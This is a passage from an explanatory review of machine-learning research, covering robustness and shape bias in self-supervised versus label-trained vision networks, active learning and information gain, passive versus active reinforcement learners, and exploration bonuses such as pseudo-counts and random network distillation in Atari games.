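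In *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020) tested eight self-supervised networks and 24 label-trained ones on twelve kinds of image distortion, and compared them with people who had seen the same distortions. Five of the self-supervised networks did no better than the label-trained ones. The other three were versions of SimCLR, which learns to match two altered views of a picture and to tell them apart from views of other pictures. These three coped much better with noise and low contrast than the label-trained networks did, although their training had used neither distortion.

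*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) found that SimCLR's robustness came from the distortions applied to its training images, namely random crops, colour changes and blur, and not from training without labels. Networks trained on labels with the same distortions were just as robust. Across all 52 models in the study, the largest gains in robustness came from bigger training sets.

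Goyal and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2022. They trained networks with SwAV on a billion randomly selected public Instagram images and reported that these networks were more robust and fairer than label-trained ones. To measure robustness, they fine-tuned every network on ImageNet's labels and then tested it on unfamiliar pictures. One fairness test found the closest match to a photographed face among 24,108 others and checked whether the two people had the same recorded gender. The last column below is the success rate for men minus the rate for women, in percentage points. The first three networks have the same architecture and size.

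| Training | Difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) | Sketches | ObjectNet | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels | 21.6 | 27.7 | 44.1 | 24 |
| ImageNet without labels | 28.0 | 32.0 | 44.7 | 31 |
| Instagram without labels | 43.6 | 40.2 | 54.3 | 9 |
| Instagram without labels, 10 billion weights | 52.7 | 45.6 | 60.2 | 2 |

On its own, removing the labels brought modest gains on difficult photographs and sketches, almost none on ObjectNet, and a wider gender gap. Most of the improvement came with the Instagram images and the larger network. This fits Geirhos and colleagues' findings on training-set size, so the two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Since the Instagram images were both more numerous and more varied than ImageNet's, the experiment can't distinguish the effect of quantity from that of variety. It also didn't include a network trained with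 labels on the same Instagram images, so it doesn't show whether labels would have reduced the gains.

A second fairness test does favour training without labels. The researchers fine-tuned each network in the same way to name what a picture shows, then gave it photographs of people. The network first trained on ImageNet with labels gave animal names such as "ape" or "swine" to 6.0% of lighter-skinned women, compared with 0.2% for the network first trained on ImageNet without labels.

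Labels also seem to help when the training images are poor. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) found that networks like SimCLR usually coped better than label-trained ones with distortions in a later task, but worse when the pixels or patches of their initial training images were distorted. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) compared SimCLR with a label-trained network on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using the same training distortions for both. As fog or frost became heavier, the label-trained network's accuracy stayed fairly steady, while SimCLR's could fall from about 80% to 40%. One likely reason is that two views of a foggy picture share the same fog, so SimCLR can match them by the fog, which doesn't help a network predict a label such as "ship".

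### Texture, shape and human errors

The usual test of whether a network relies on shape or texture uses pictures in which the two conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Researchers count only the answers that match one or the other:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

In Geirhos and colleagues' 2020 study, most self-supervised networks relied heavily on texture, as label-trained ones did. The three versions of SimCLR scored about 0.4 on shape bias, roughly the same as one of the label-trained networks. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) gives a score of 0.96 for people.

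The study also asked whether networks get the same pictures wrong as people do. Two accurate observers will agree on most pictures by chance, so the researchers corrected for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. If a person and a network are each right on 80% of pictures, they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. κ is the agreement above chance divided by the most that is possible, so if they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.32. Both kinds of network agreed far less with people than with each other, and a self-supervised network agreed with a label-trained one about as well as two label-trained networks did. There are exceptions in narrower tasks. In *Unsupervised learning predicts human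 perception and misperception of gloss*, networks trained without labels predicted people's mistakes in judging how shiny a surface is.

Later work also found that the training images matter more to shape bias than the labels do. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) altered training images to imitate how a child's eyesight develops. One version of a label-trained network reached a shape bias of 0.83, though its accuracy fell by 4.3 points, and a self-supervised version showed the same pattern.

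Shape bias is a ratio, so it goes up when a network gets worse at using texture, even if it gets no better at using shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) measured the use of each cue separately and found differences between training methods that the ratio hides. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) avoided the ratio by testing networks on pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A network gets a point only if it recognises both, and with nine possible categories, guessing succeeds about once in 81 tries.

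A moderately sized DINOv2 scored 61.1%, compared with 23.6% for a label-trained transformer (a network that divides a picture into patches and lets them exchange information). A caption-trained SigLIP network scored 77.8%, although it was slightly less accurate on ImageNet than the label-trained transformer. Doshi and colleagues then restricted the exchange between patches in the middle layers. DINOv2's score collapsed when patches could draw only on close neighbours but hardly changed when they could draw only on more distant patches, so it was evidently using the arrangement of the whole picture.

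This difference is much larger than any Geirhos and colleagues found between the two kinds of network in 2020. It may come from the self-supervised task, but it may also come from the training data. The 86 models in the study already existed and had been trained on different collections of images, and DINOv2's 142 million images are over a hundred times as many as ImageNet has. A fair test would compare DINOv2 with a transformer trained with labels on the same images.

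### Recordings from the brain

Neuroscientists compare networks with brains by showing both the same pictures. They typically fit a weighted sum of the network's units to each recorded neuron's responses to some of the pictures, then check how well that sum predicts the neuron's responses to the rest. For years, networks trained on labels gave the best predictions for the primate visual system, even though monkeys don't learn to see from a thousand class labels.

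In 2021, Zhuang and colleagues tested self-supervised networks against recordings from single neurons in non-human primates. According to *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, the networks in their study that learned to tell individual images apart matched the recordings as well as label-trained ones did in an early visual area, V1, and in two later ones, V4 and IT. Networks that learned to rebuild a picture, restore its colour or predict the next frame of a video did worse. The match was also weaker, though still present, when networks were trained on video from cameras on babies' heads. The 2021 study used non-human primates, but the paper describing it reached much the same conclusion from recordings of people's brains.

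Self-supervised networks predicted responses in the primate visual system as well as label-trained networks did, so labels are not necessary for a good match. This equal accuracy can't show that the brain learns in the same way as self-supervised networks.

Self-supervised networks have predicted responses in the mouse visual cortex better than a label-trained network, but the absence of labels explains only part of the difference. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* scored networks against a ceiling set by how well one mouse's responses predict another's. The best self-supervised networks reached 90% of that ceiling, compared with 56% for VGG16, a label-trained network from earlier studies. VGG16 also had more layers and received sharper images than a mouse would see. The paper gives these two differences, along with the absence of labels, as reasons for the better match.

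## How a learner chooses which data to gather

The networks compared so far had no influence on which pictures they received. A learner that chooses its own examples can sometimes need far fewer answers from people, and the example of a row of strawberries shows why.

Suppose a grower sorts 1,000 strawberries from palest to reddest. The berries are ripe from some point onwards, and a program has to find that boundary by asking the grower about one berry at a time. It starts with berry 500. If the grower calls it unripe, all the paler berries are unripe too, so the program moves on to berry 750. Each answer roughly halves the number of places where the boundary could be, from 1,001 to 501, then 251, so the program needs at most ten answers to find it.

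Suppose the program gets answers about berries picked at random. It can't determine the exact boundary until it has answers for both the last unripe berry and the first ripe one, which takes about 667 answers on average. After ten random answers, the boundary could typically still be anywhere in a stretch of about 170 berries.

In active learning, a program selects the cases that people label. Researchers call learning from a random sample passive learning. Most uses tolerate a small error e, the share of new cases that the finished classifier gets wrong. To bring the error down to e, the program needs a label close to the boundary, and a random example lands that close only about once in 1/e tries. For the strawberry problem, the general contrast is therefore:

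random examples: about 1/e labels

chosen examples: about log₂(1/e) labels

To reach an error rate of 1%, a program needs roughly 100 labels if the examples are picked at random, or 7 if it chooses which examples to have labelled. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, gives a more extreme case, in which about 20 chosen labels replace a million random ones. The program still needs a large supply of unlabelled examples to search through, about 1/e of them, where e is the target error rate, so choosing reduces only the number of labels.

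### When choosing saves little

Halving works because every answer about a strawberry also settles the berries on one side of it. Many problems have no such order. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, shows that a learner may need many more questions when the class to be found is rare and could be anywhere. Suppose the 1,000 berries lie in the order of picking, and ten neighbouring ones are mouldy. A "not mouldy" answer rules out only the few positions near that berry. Finding the mouldy berries by asking about every tenth one can take 100 questions, and no better order of questions avoids this.

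Once the program has found one mouldy berry, halving works again, and at most four more answers locate the whole patch. A person who can point to a mouldy berry therefore saves most of the work. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) shows analytically that asking people for a counterexample to the program's current guesses can be exponentially more powerful than asking for the label of a particular case.

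Wrong answers do a different kind of damage. If the grower misjudges berry 500, the program searches the wrong half and no later answer brings it back. It can guard against this by asking about several neighbouring berries, but that uses up answers. Let ν be the error of the best classifier the program could possibly pick. When e is much smaller than ν, and leaving out factors that depend on the problem, the survey by Dasgupta gives these rates:

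random examples: about ν/e² labels

chosen examples: about ν²/e² labels

If the best classifier is wrong on 10% of cases, choosing which examples to label cuts the number of labels needed by a factor of about ten. That factor stays at ten however small e becomes, so the exponential saving is lost. For two decades even this smaller saving was in doubt for some problems, because the general proofs contained an extra factor that could cancel it. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removed that factor from the main term and proved that every class of classifiers benefits from choosing when the data are noisy. The mouldy berries example doesn't contradict this result, because its labels contain no noise.

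### Scoring the candidates

Photographs cannot be lined up in order and searched by halves like the strawberries, so a program that classifies them needs a score for each candidate. The simplest method is uncertainty sampling. The network computes class probabilities for every unlabelled photograph, and the program requests the label of the one whose probabilities have the highest entropy. It chooses a photograph with a 50% probability of being ripe over one with a 90% probability. In the strawberry example, this method picks a berry close to the current estimate of the boundary.

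A prediction of 50% can have two causes, though. The network may have had too few examples of that kind, or the answer may really be a toss-up, as when growers disagree about a half-red berry. More labels help only in the first case. Information gain separates the two by asking how much an observation would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, the unknown numbers that govern its predictions:

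information gain = I(observation; parameters | history)

= H(parameters | history) − E[ H(parameters | history, observation) ]

H is entropy, the history is everything observed so far, and E averages over the answers that might come back. The gain can also be calculated from the predictions alone, as the uncertainty about the answer minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the parameters were known. Take three berries and two models that fit the existing labels equally well:

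| Berry | Chance of "ripe", model 1 | Chance of "ripe", model 2 | Uncertainty about the answer | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| B | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| C | 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |

The average prediction is 50% for all three berries, so uncertainty sampling ranks them equally. Only an answer about A shows for certain which model is right. An answer about B can't help tell the models apart, because both predict 50%.

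Halving maximises information gain. With 1,001 possible boundaries, the program starts with about 10 bits of uncertainty, and a question about berry 500 removes about one bit. A question about berry 10 would remove 0.08 bits on average, because the answer is almost certainly "unripe".

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used this measure to design experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. MacKay (1992) applied it to selecting training data in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, and pointed out that it does not depend on how the model will later be tested or used. MacKay also noted that it assumes the right answer is among the hypotheses being considered, which might be its main weakness. If ripeness depends on smell as well as colour, a program that considers only colour boundaries will choose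 the wrong data even though it calculates its gains precisely.

Information gain can also serve as an intrinsic reward for an agent. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) prove in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that such a reward falls to zero as the agent becomes certain how its environment works.

### One round, and how it goes wrong

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) describes active learning as three repeated steps. Suppose a program has 100 labelled photographs and a pool of 10,000 unlabelled ones. It first scores every photograph in the pool. An ordinary network has a single set of weights and gives only one prediction per photograph, but engineers can get several predictions by training several networks, or by switching off random parts of one, and base the score on how much the predictions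 differ. The program then selects the photograph with the highest score and gets its label from a person. Finally, it adds the labelled photograph to the training set and retrains the network, which changes the scores for the next round.

Because the queries depend on the network's current errors, the training set becomes less and less like the data the network will be used on. Dasgupta illustrates the danger with four clumps of points on a line, which hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data from left to right. The first clump is negative, the second is positive, the third is half negative and half positive, and the fourth is positive. A small random sample will probably come from the two large outer clumps, and a boundary drawn midway between them falls in the third. The program then requests labels for points near that boundary, all of them in the third clump, and never tests the second. Even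 with unlimited labels, it settles on a classifier with an error of 5%, although a boundary to the left of the second clump would have an error of only 2.5%.

The remedy is to keep every classifier that still fits the labels and request a label for any point on which those classifiers disagree. With only the outer clumps labelled, any boundary between them fits, so the program does request labels from the second clump. This method exponentially reduces the number of labels needed on many noise-free problems, even though it doesn't look for the most informative point to label.

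A question can look informative even when the network cannot learn from it. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested active learning on networks that answer questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, a wide variety of active learning methods failed to beat random selection. The methods kept choosing groups of questions that the models could not learn to answer, such as those about writing in the picture or those that need outside knowledge. Active learning saved more labels when the pool contained fewer of these questions. A model that can read could presumably learn from many of them, so a question's usefulness depends partly on the learner.

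A learner may also query noisy examples, since labels are often least reliable near a decision boundary. One solution is to let the classifier abstain. The algorithm in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) is guaranteed to abstain only where both labels are almost equally likely, which keeps it from using up its labels on those cases.

Information gain avoids pure noise, but it treats all information about the parameters as equally valuable. Bickford Smith and colleagues give the extreme example of a learner that has to predict a smooth curve between 0 and 1 but can measure it anywhere on an infinite line. Measurements far from that interval and from each other each reveal something new about the curve, so the total information can grow without limit while the predictions between 0 and 1 hardly improve. Data collected from the web presents a milder form of the same problem.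 In one of the researchers' experiments, accuracy fell as the pool of examples grew, because a larger pool contained more obscure examples for the learner to choose.

Their solution scores a candidate by how much its label would reduce uncertainty about the labels of typical cases. Choosing data this way gave better predictions than choosing by ordinary information gain across a range of datasets, with the largest improvements where much of the pool was irrelevant. But somebody has to specify which cases are typical. MacKay's measure did not require this, so it could not separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

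### When two learners receive the same data

In active learning, a learner that chooses its examples ends up with different ones from a learner that gets them at random. Choosing may also matter when both learners see the same examples. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment on pairs of kittens. One kitten in each pair walked around, and an apparatus used its movements to carry the other, in a basket, through the same scenes. Only the kittens that walked learned to guide their movements by sight in the normal way.

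The experiment took away the choice of the kitten in the basket, but also its chance to learn how its own movements affect what it sees, because its view did not change to match when it moved its legs. Either loss could explain the result.

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) adapted the experiment for neural networks. They named their version after the tandem bicycle, on which both riders travel the same route but only the front one steers. Two networks of the same design, with different random starting weights, learned to play Atari video games. Only one of them, the active network, played during training, and both trained on the record of its play, using the same batches in the same order. Unlike the kitten in the basket, the passive network had full information about which actions led to which screens.

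The passive network generally did far worse. In a repeat of the comparison on 57 games, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average after 100 million steps.

The reason is that the passive network overestimates some actions that the active network seldom took. Each network estimates how many points will follow from every possible action and plays the one with the highest estimate. Actions that the active network rates badly rarely appear in the record, so the passive network has to extrapolate their value from other examples. When it plays, it picks the actions whose value it has overestimated. An active network that makes the same error tries the action, scores few points and lowers its estimate. The passive network's estimates are not corrected this way, because it plays only in tests and the results do not enter the training data.

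Several variations support this explanation:

- When the active network made more random moves, which put more of the neglected actions on record, the passive network came closer to its level.
- Extra training on the same data made the passive network worse, so it was not simply learning too slowly.
- When 10–20% of the passive network's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank considerably. At 50% it disappeared.

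In one test, the researchers copied a network that already played well, froze the original and trained the copy on the original's play. Although the two networks started with identical weights, training on data it hadn't gathered itself was enough to make the copy's performance collapse quickly in all but the easiest games.

The active network chose its moves to score points, with some random moves mixed in, and not for the information they would bring, so this result isn't evidence for curiosity. It had an advantage because its data exposed its own errors. The gap also closed when the passive network used the active network's layers for all but its last layer and trained only that last layer, so the data were good enough for learning to use an existing representation.

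Learning is easier for a network that only names pictures, since its answers do not affect which picture comes next. It can also benefit from data that another learner has chosen. Toddlers choose much of what they see by picking things up and holding them close. In *Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning* (2018), Bambach, Crandall and colleagues put head cameras on toddlers and parents who were playing with the same toys, then trained networks to recognise the toys from each set of recordings. The toddlers' views produced the better networks. These views included many large, clear images of each toy and a greater variety of unusual ones.

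The order of the views may also matter. In *Curriculum Learning With Infant Egocentric Videos* (2023), Sheybani and colleagues trained self-supervised networks on head-camera video from infants of different ages. They got the best results when training began with video from the youngest infants, which was slower and simpler. In both studies, the children's behaviour shaped the data and the researchers decided how to use them, so the networks did not choose any of their own training data.

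### Searching the web for pictures

*Internet Explorer* (Li, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that gathers images from the web, which gives it much more choice than a fixed pool. The program starts with a small unlabelled collection, such as photographs of pets, and searches for other pictures that might help a network represent that collection well. No person labels the pictures it finds.

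The program draws a concept from a dictionary of 146,347 nouns, and a language model may add a descriptive word, turning "duck" into "baby duck". It sends the phrase to Google's image search, downloads the top 100 results and trains the network on them with a self-supervised method. It then scores each picture by the average similarity between its representation and those of the 15 closest pictures in the target collection. The program keeps the higher-scoring half of the downloads and uses the scores to decide what to search for next. If "golden retriever" scored well, the program raises its estimate for "labrador retriever" without searching for it. The 250 most promising concepts get 80% of the searches, and the rest of the dictionary gets the other 20%.

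For the pets collection, only about 0.3% of the dictionary concerned cats, dogs and their wild relatives. The program found its first dog concept in the second round and its first cat concept in the fourth. After each discovery, it quickly moved its searches towards similar concepts. A full run took 30 to 40 hours on one graphics processor and downloaded over a million pictures.

The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe on each target collection. CLIP, the caption-trained network, had learned from 400 million pictures.

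| Collection | Before searching | Random concepts | Chosen concepts | Chosen concepts with describing words | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (Birdsnap) | 39.9 | 39.6 | 43.4 | 54.4 | 57.1 |
| Flowers | 94.6 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 98.4 | 96.0 |
| Food | 78.3 | 77.0 | 80.5 | 82.2 | 86.4 |
| Pets | 85.3 | 85.6 | 86.8 | 89.6 | 88.4 |
| Everyday objects (PASCAL VOC) | 58.0 | 70.2 | 68.5 | 80.1 | 86.7 |

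The fairest way to test whether choosing helps is to compare the random concepts with the chosen ones, because neither used describing words. Choosing helped by one to four points on the four specialised collections, but random searches did slightly better on PASCAL VOC, which covers many kinds of everyday object. Describing words often helped more than the choice of concept did. The table has no result for random concepts with describing words, so some of the final column's lead may have little to do with choosing.

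Two ways of scoring pictures worked poorly. When Li and colleagues rewarded pictures on which the network's training error was high, the program tended to choose odd, noisy images, and accuracy on food fell from 84.6% to 81.2% in a version of the experiment that also used the names of the target classes. When they scored by the single closest picture, the program gave high scores to pictures of zebras and books because a few strange photographs in the food collection resembled them.

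Internet Explorer changes its searches as the network's representation changes, whereas the automatic selection behind DINOv3 was complete before the new network began to learn. The program chose where to look for pictures of pets, but the researchers supplied the target collection, and the search engine relied on captions and other text that people had written around the pictures.

### A rule for selecting and a policy that selects

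In uncertainty sampling, a program applies a human-written selection rule to the network's outputs. The queries change from round to round because the network's predictions change. Training adjusts the network's weights to fit the new label but doesn't reward good queries. Internet Explorer does learn which concepts lead to useful images, but a fixed procedure turns those estimates into searches, and the image network isn't rewarded for good searches.

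Training adjusts a selection policy's weights according to how useful its choices turned out to be. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) trained such policies on three kinds of problem. In the first, the policy chose where to measure an unknown curved surface. Measurements were precise in some squares of a checkerboard pattern and noisy in others. In the second, the policy played Mastermind, guessing a hidden row of coloured pegs and learning how close each guess came. In the third, it had to work out the rules by which potions transform stones.

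A second network predicted the results. It had trained beforehand on random queries and its weights stayed frozen, but it could use earlier results as input, much as a language model uses the earlier part of a text. The policy earned a reward when a result improved those predictions, and this reward approximates information gain in problems of this kind. On the surface problem, policies trained this way did as well as one rewarded directly for final accuracy. They also still worked in versions of Mastermind and the potion problem with random interference. The researchers then used one version of the reward to score 1,000 series of measurements made by a random policy on the surface problem. The highest-scoring series tended to avoid the noisy squares.

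These are small problems, and the noisy squares were in the same places every time, so the policy could learn their positions during training. The data it gathered improved the second network's predictions without changing any weights, so the model chose its own training data in a weaker sense than the phrase suggests. But a trained network does make the choices. Given a new surface from the same family, the policy picks its measurements based on the results so far, without anyone calculating a score for the candidates or a reward for the choice.

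## Rewards for surprise and novelty

A reward can improve a policy only if the agent sometimes earns it. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) used a task from the game *Doom* in which the reward is hard to reach. The map has nine rooms, and the agent earns one point for finding a vest and nothing for anything else. From the farthest room, even the best route takes about 350 steps. An untrained agent moves at random and almost every attempt scores zero, so the scores give no basis for favoring better attempts over worse ones during training.

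The best-known case is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure in rooms full of traps. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a player pressing buttons at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves that room once every few million. DQN, the network that made Atari games a standard test, reached 0% of the average human score, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*.

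DQN explored with a rule called ε-greedy, usually playing the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally playing a random one. This is often enough when rewards are only a few moves away. But if reaching a reward takes 20 correct moves in a row, with four options for each move, random play finds it about once in a trillion tries.

An exploration bonus gives the agent points along the way:

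r = r_ext + β r_int

The single weight β serves the same purpose as the earlier λ, since only the relative weight of the two rewards affects which policy is best. While r_ext stays at zero, the policy learns from r_int alone.

### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has been in a situation before. If N is the number of visits, then

r_int = 1 / √N

The bonus uses a square root because the error of an average over N observations typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The bonus therefore falls at the same rate as the agent's uncertainty about what happens there.

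Suppose an agent has to choose between two rooms and β is 1. Room A has a coin worth 0.3 points, and the agent has been there 100 times. Room B has never yielded any points, but the agent has been there only four times.

| Room | Visits | Extrinsic reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Room B has the higher total, so the agent goes there. After three more visits, room B's bonus falls to 0.38, and room A has the higher total again.

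Plain counting doesn't work for video games, because the exact same screen rarely comes up twice. An enemy a few pixels further left makes a new screen with a count of zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate that they called a pseudo-count. They trained a model to assign each screen a probability, based on the screens the agent had already met. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability after it has trained on that screen once. If these were simple frequencies, with N visits among n screens, then ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for N gives

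N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing a screen once more raises the probability the model assigns to it from 2% to 3%, the pseudo-count is about 1.9 and the bonus about 0.72. If the probability rises only from 2% to 2.01%, the pseudo-count is about 196 and the bonus about 0.07. A familiar kind of screen hardly changes the model, so it earns only a small bonus even if its exact pixels are new.

Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road. Although the cars were in different places each time the chicken reached the far side, the pseudo-count for that event started near zero and rose roughly in proportion to the true number of crossings. It stayed well below the true number, but for a bonus, an accurate count matters less than correctly ranking events by how often they have occurred.

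The researchers also proved that, for a suitable model of which screens are common, the information gained from a screen can't exceed 1/√N, where N is the screen's pseudo-count. A bonus of that size therefore encourages at least as much exploration as one based on information gain.

Most earlier agents had averaged close to zero points on *Montezuma's Revenge*. With the bonus, the agent consistently got through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms after 50 million frames of play, and one run reached 6,600 points.

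### Errors of a world model

Pathak and colleagues rewarded the agent when its world model badly predicted what an action would do, whereas a count bonus requires no such prediction. The obvious version predicts the pixels of the next screen. They illustrate its weakness with leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so the error stays high and the agent keeps earning reward for looking at a tree that has no effect on it.

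They therefore made the predictions in a learned representation, φ, which they trained on a different task. A network receives the screens before and after a move, s and s′, turns each into a list of numbers, and has to infer the agent's action from the two lists. If the agent turns left, the corridor slides to the right on the screen, so the network has to encode the corridor's position. The leaves move the same way whichever way the agent turns, so they don't help the network infer the action, and training doesn't push it to encode them. This training is self-supervised because the targets are the agent's own actions.

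The world model then predicts the next representation from the current one and the action, a:

r_int = (η/2) × ‖f(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖²

The function f is the world model, and η scales the reward. If the model predicts (0.2, 0.9) and the next screen gives (0.6, 0.6), the squared differences are 0.16 and 0.09. With η at 1, the reward is half their sum, or 0.125.

Ideally, this representation should include only what the agent controls and what can affect the agent, such as another driver's car. Guessing the agent's action gives the network a direct incentive to represent the first but not the second, so it may miss something important that the agent can't immediately influence.

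With this reward and no points from the game, an agent got through a large part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros*. In *Doom*, it learned to walk along corridors instead of bumping into walls, and that behaviour carried over to a new map with different textures.

### Imitating a random network

Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues developed at OpenAI, uses a prediction task that has nothing to do with the game. One network, the target, gets random weights that never change. It turns every screen into an arbitrary list of numbers, but always the same list for the same screen. A second network, the predictor, trains on the screens the agent visits and learns to produce the same lists. The reward is its error:

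r_int = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

Here f is the target and f̂ is the predictor. The predictor matches the target well on screens like those it has trained on and usually poorly on others, so a large error suggests that the agent has reached a new place.

A prediction can fail because the network has had too few similar examples, because the outcome depends on chance, because the network lacks the necessary information or is too simple, or because training went badly. Only a lack of examples shows that a place is new. To avoid some of the other causes, random network distillation measures novelty by how badly a predictor network copies the meaningless numbers produced by a target network. Those numbers don't depend on chance, and the two networks can have the same design, so the predictor can in principle match the target.

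Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on handwritten digits, mostly zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new examples of that digit fell as the number of training examples of it increased.

They then compared three agents on six Atari games with rare rewards. One had no bonus, one had the random network bonus, and one was rewarded for the errors of a world model that predicted the random network's output for the next screen.

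| Game | No bonus | World-model error | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| *Pitfall!* | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

The score of 8,152 on *Montezuma's Revenge* made news in 2018 because no earlier method had beaten the average human at the game without human demonstrations or access to its internal state. The agent needed about two billion frames of practice. The bonus made a large difference in three of the six games and little or none in the others.

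Even without any points from the game, an agent with this bonus found more than half of the rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but it seldom finished the first level. Finishing it requires saving two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on nearer ones, and the bonus gave too little reward for saving them. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that Go-Explore, a later program that returns to places it has already reached before exploring further, scored far above the human world record of 1.2 million.

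### Playing without a score

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents without any extrinsic reward in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents received reward only for a world model's prediction errors, and the researchers used game scores only for evaluation. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because an agent can do well at some games just by learning to avoid that signal.

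Agents that learned their representation by predicting actions outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents that used the output of a frozen random network as their representation did so in 70%. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere.

In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Each brick that disappears makes the pattern more complicated and harder to predict, so the agent earned curiosity rewards and game points with the same moves. The *Mario* agent reached 11 levels and defeated bosses because every new area was unpredictable. In *Bowling*, the agent played better than agents trained on a simplified version of the score. OpenAI attributes this to the scoreboard, which flashes in a hard-to-predict way after a strike.

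Burda and colleagues suggest that game design partly explains the agents' success. To keep players interested, designers put new scenery behind each obstacle and send players who fail back to the start. The start soon becomes predictable, so the agents had a reason to stay alive even without a penalty for dying. The designers had built much of the guidance into the environment instead of the reward.

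The two kinds of reward don't always favour the same behaviour. In *Pong*, an agent playing against the computer tried to prolong the game rather than win it. When one agent controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that the game software malfunctioned. In some games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curiosity-driven agents could do worse than random play. An agent can beat random play and still play badly, so the 75% figure shows only that curiosity often leads to some useful behaviour.

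### One game and sixty

By 2019, researchers had spent several years improving their bonuses, with *Montezuma's Revenge* as the main test. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021), Taïga, Fedus and colleagues asked whether the progress carried over to other games. Earlier papers had used different learning algorithms and amounts of training, which made their results hard to compare. Taïga and colleagues added each bonus to the same agent, Rainbow, and trained each version for 200 million frames.

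On *Montezuma's Revenge*, pseudo-counts and the newer random network distillation both averaged close to 5,000 points, far above ε-greedy. Pathak's prediction-error bonus did only slightly better than no bonus. On six other games that researchers had considered hard to explore, the bonuses had no advantage over ε-greedy, which clearly won on *Gravitar*. Across 60 Atari games, the bonuses improved some scores and lowered others by about as much.

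The researchers had tuned each bonus's settings, such as β, for *Montezuma's Revenge*, as was usual at the time. To find out whether this caused the poor results, they retuned two of the bonuses on five easier games, but the overall results did not change. Training for a billion frames on the hard games did not help either. They concluded that better learning algorithms might explain much of the progress that others had credited to exploration.

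In an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) acknowledged that they had tested only the bonus from random network distillation, without other techniques that had been critical to the original paper's score.

Later work confirmed part of the criticism. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) tested a small change to ε-greedy, in which the agent repeats a randomly chosen action for several steps. This raised scores on hard games with little loss on the rest of a 57-game set. Bonuses often raised scores on the hard games even more, a more favourable result than Taïga's, but lowered them significantly on other games. A survey, *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), also found that bonuses help greatly on several hard tasks but may have no effect, or even reduce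 performance, on others.

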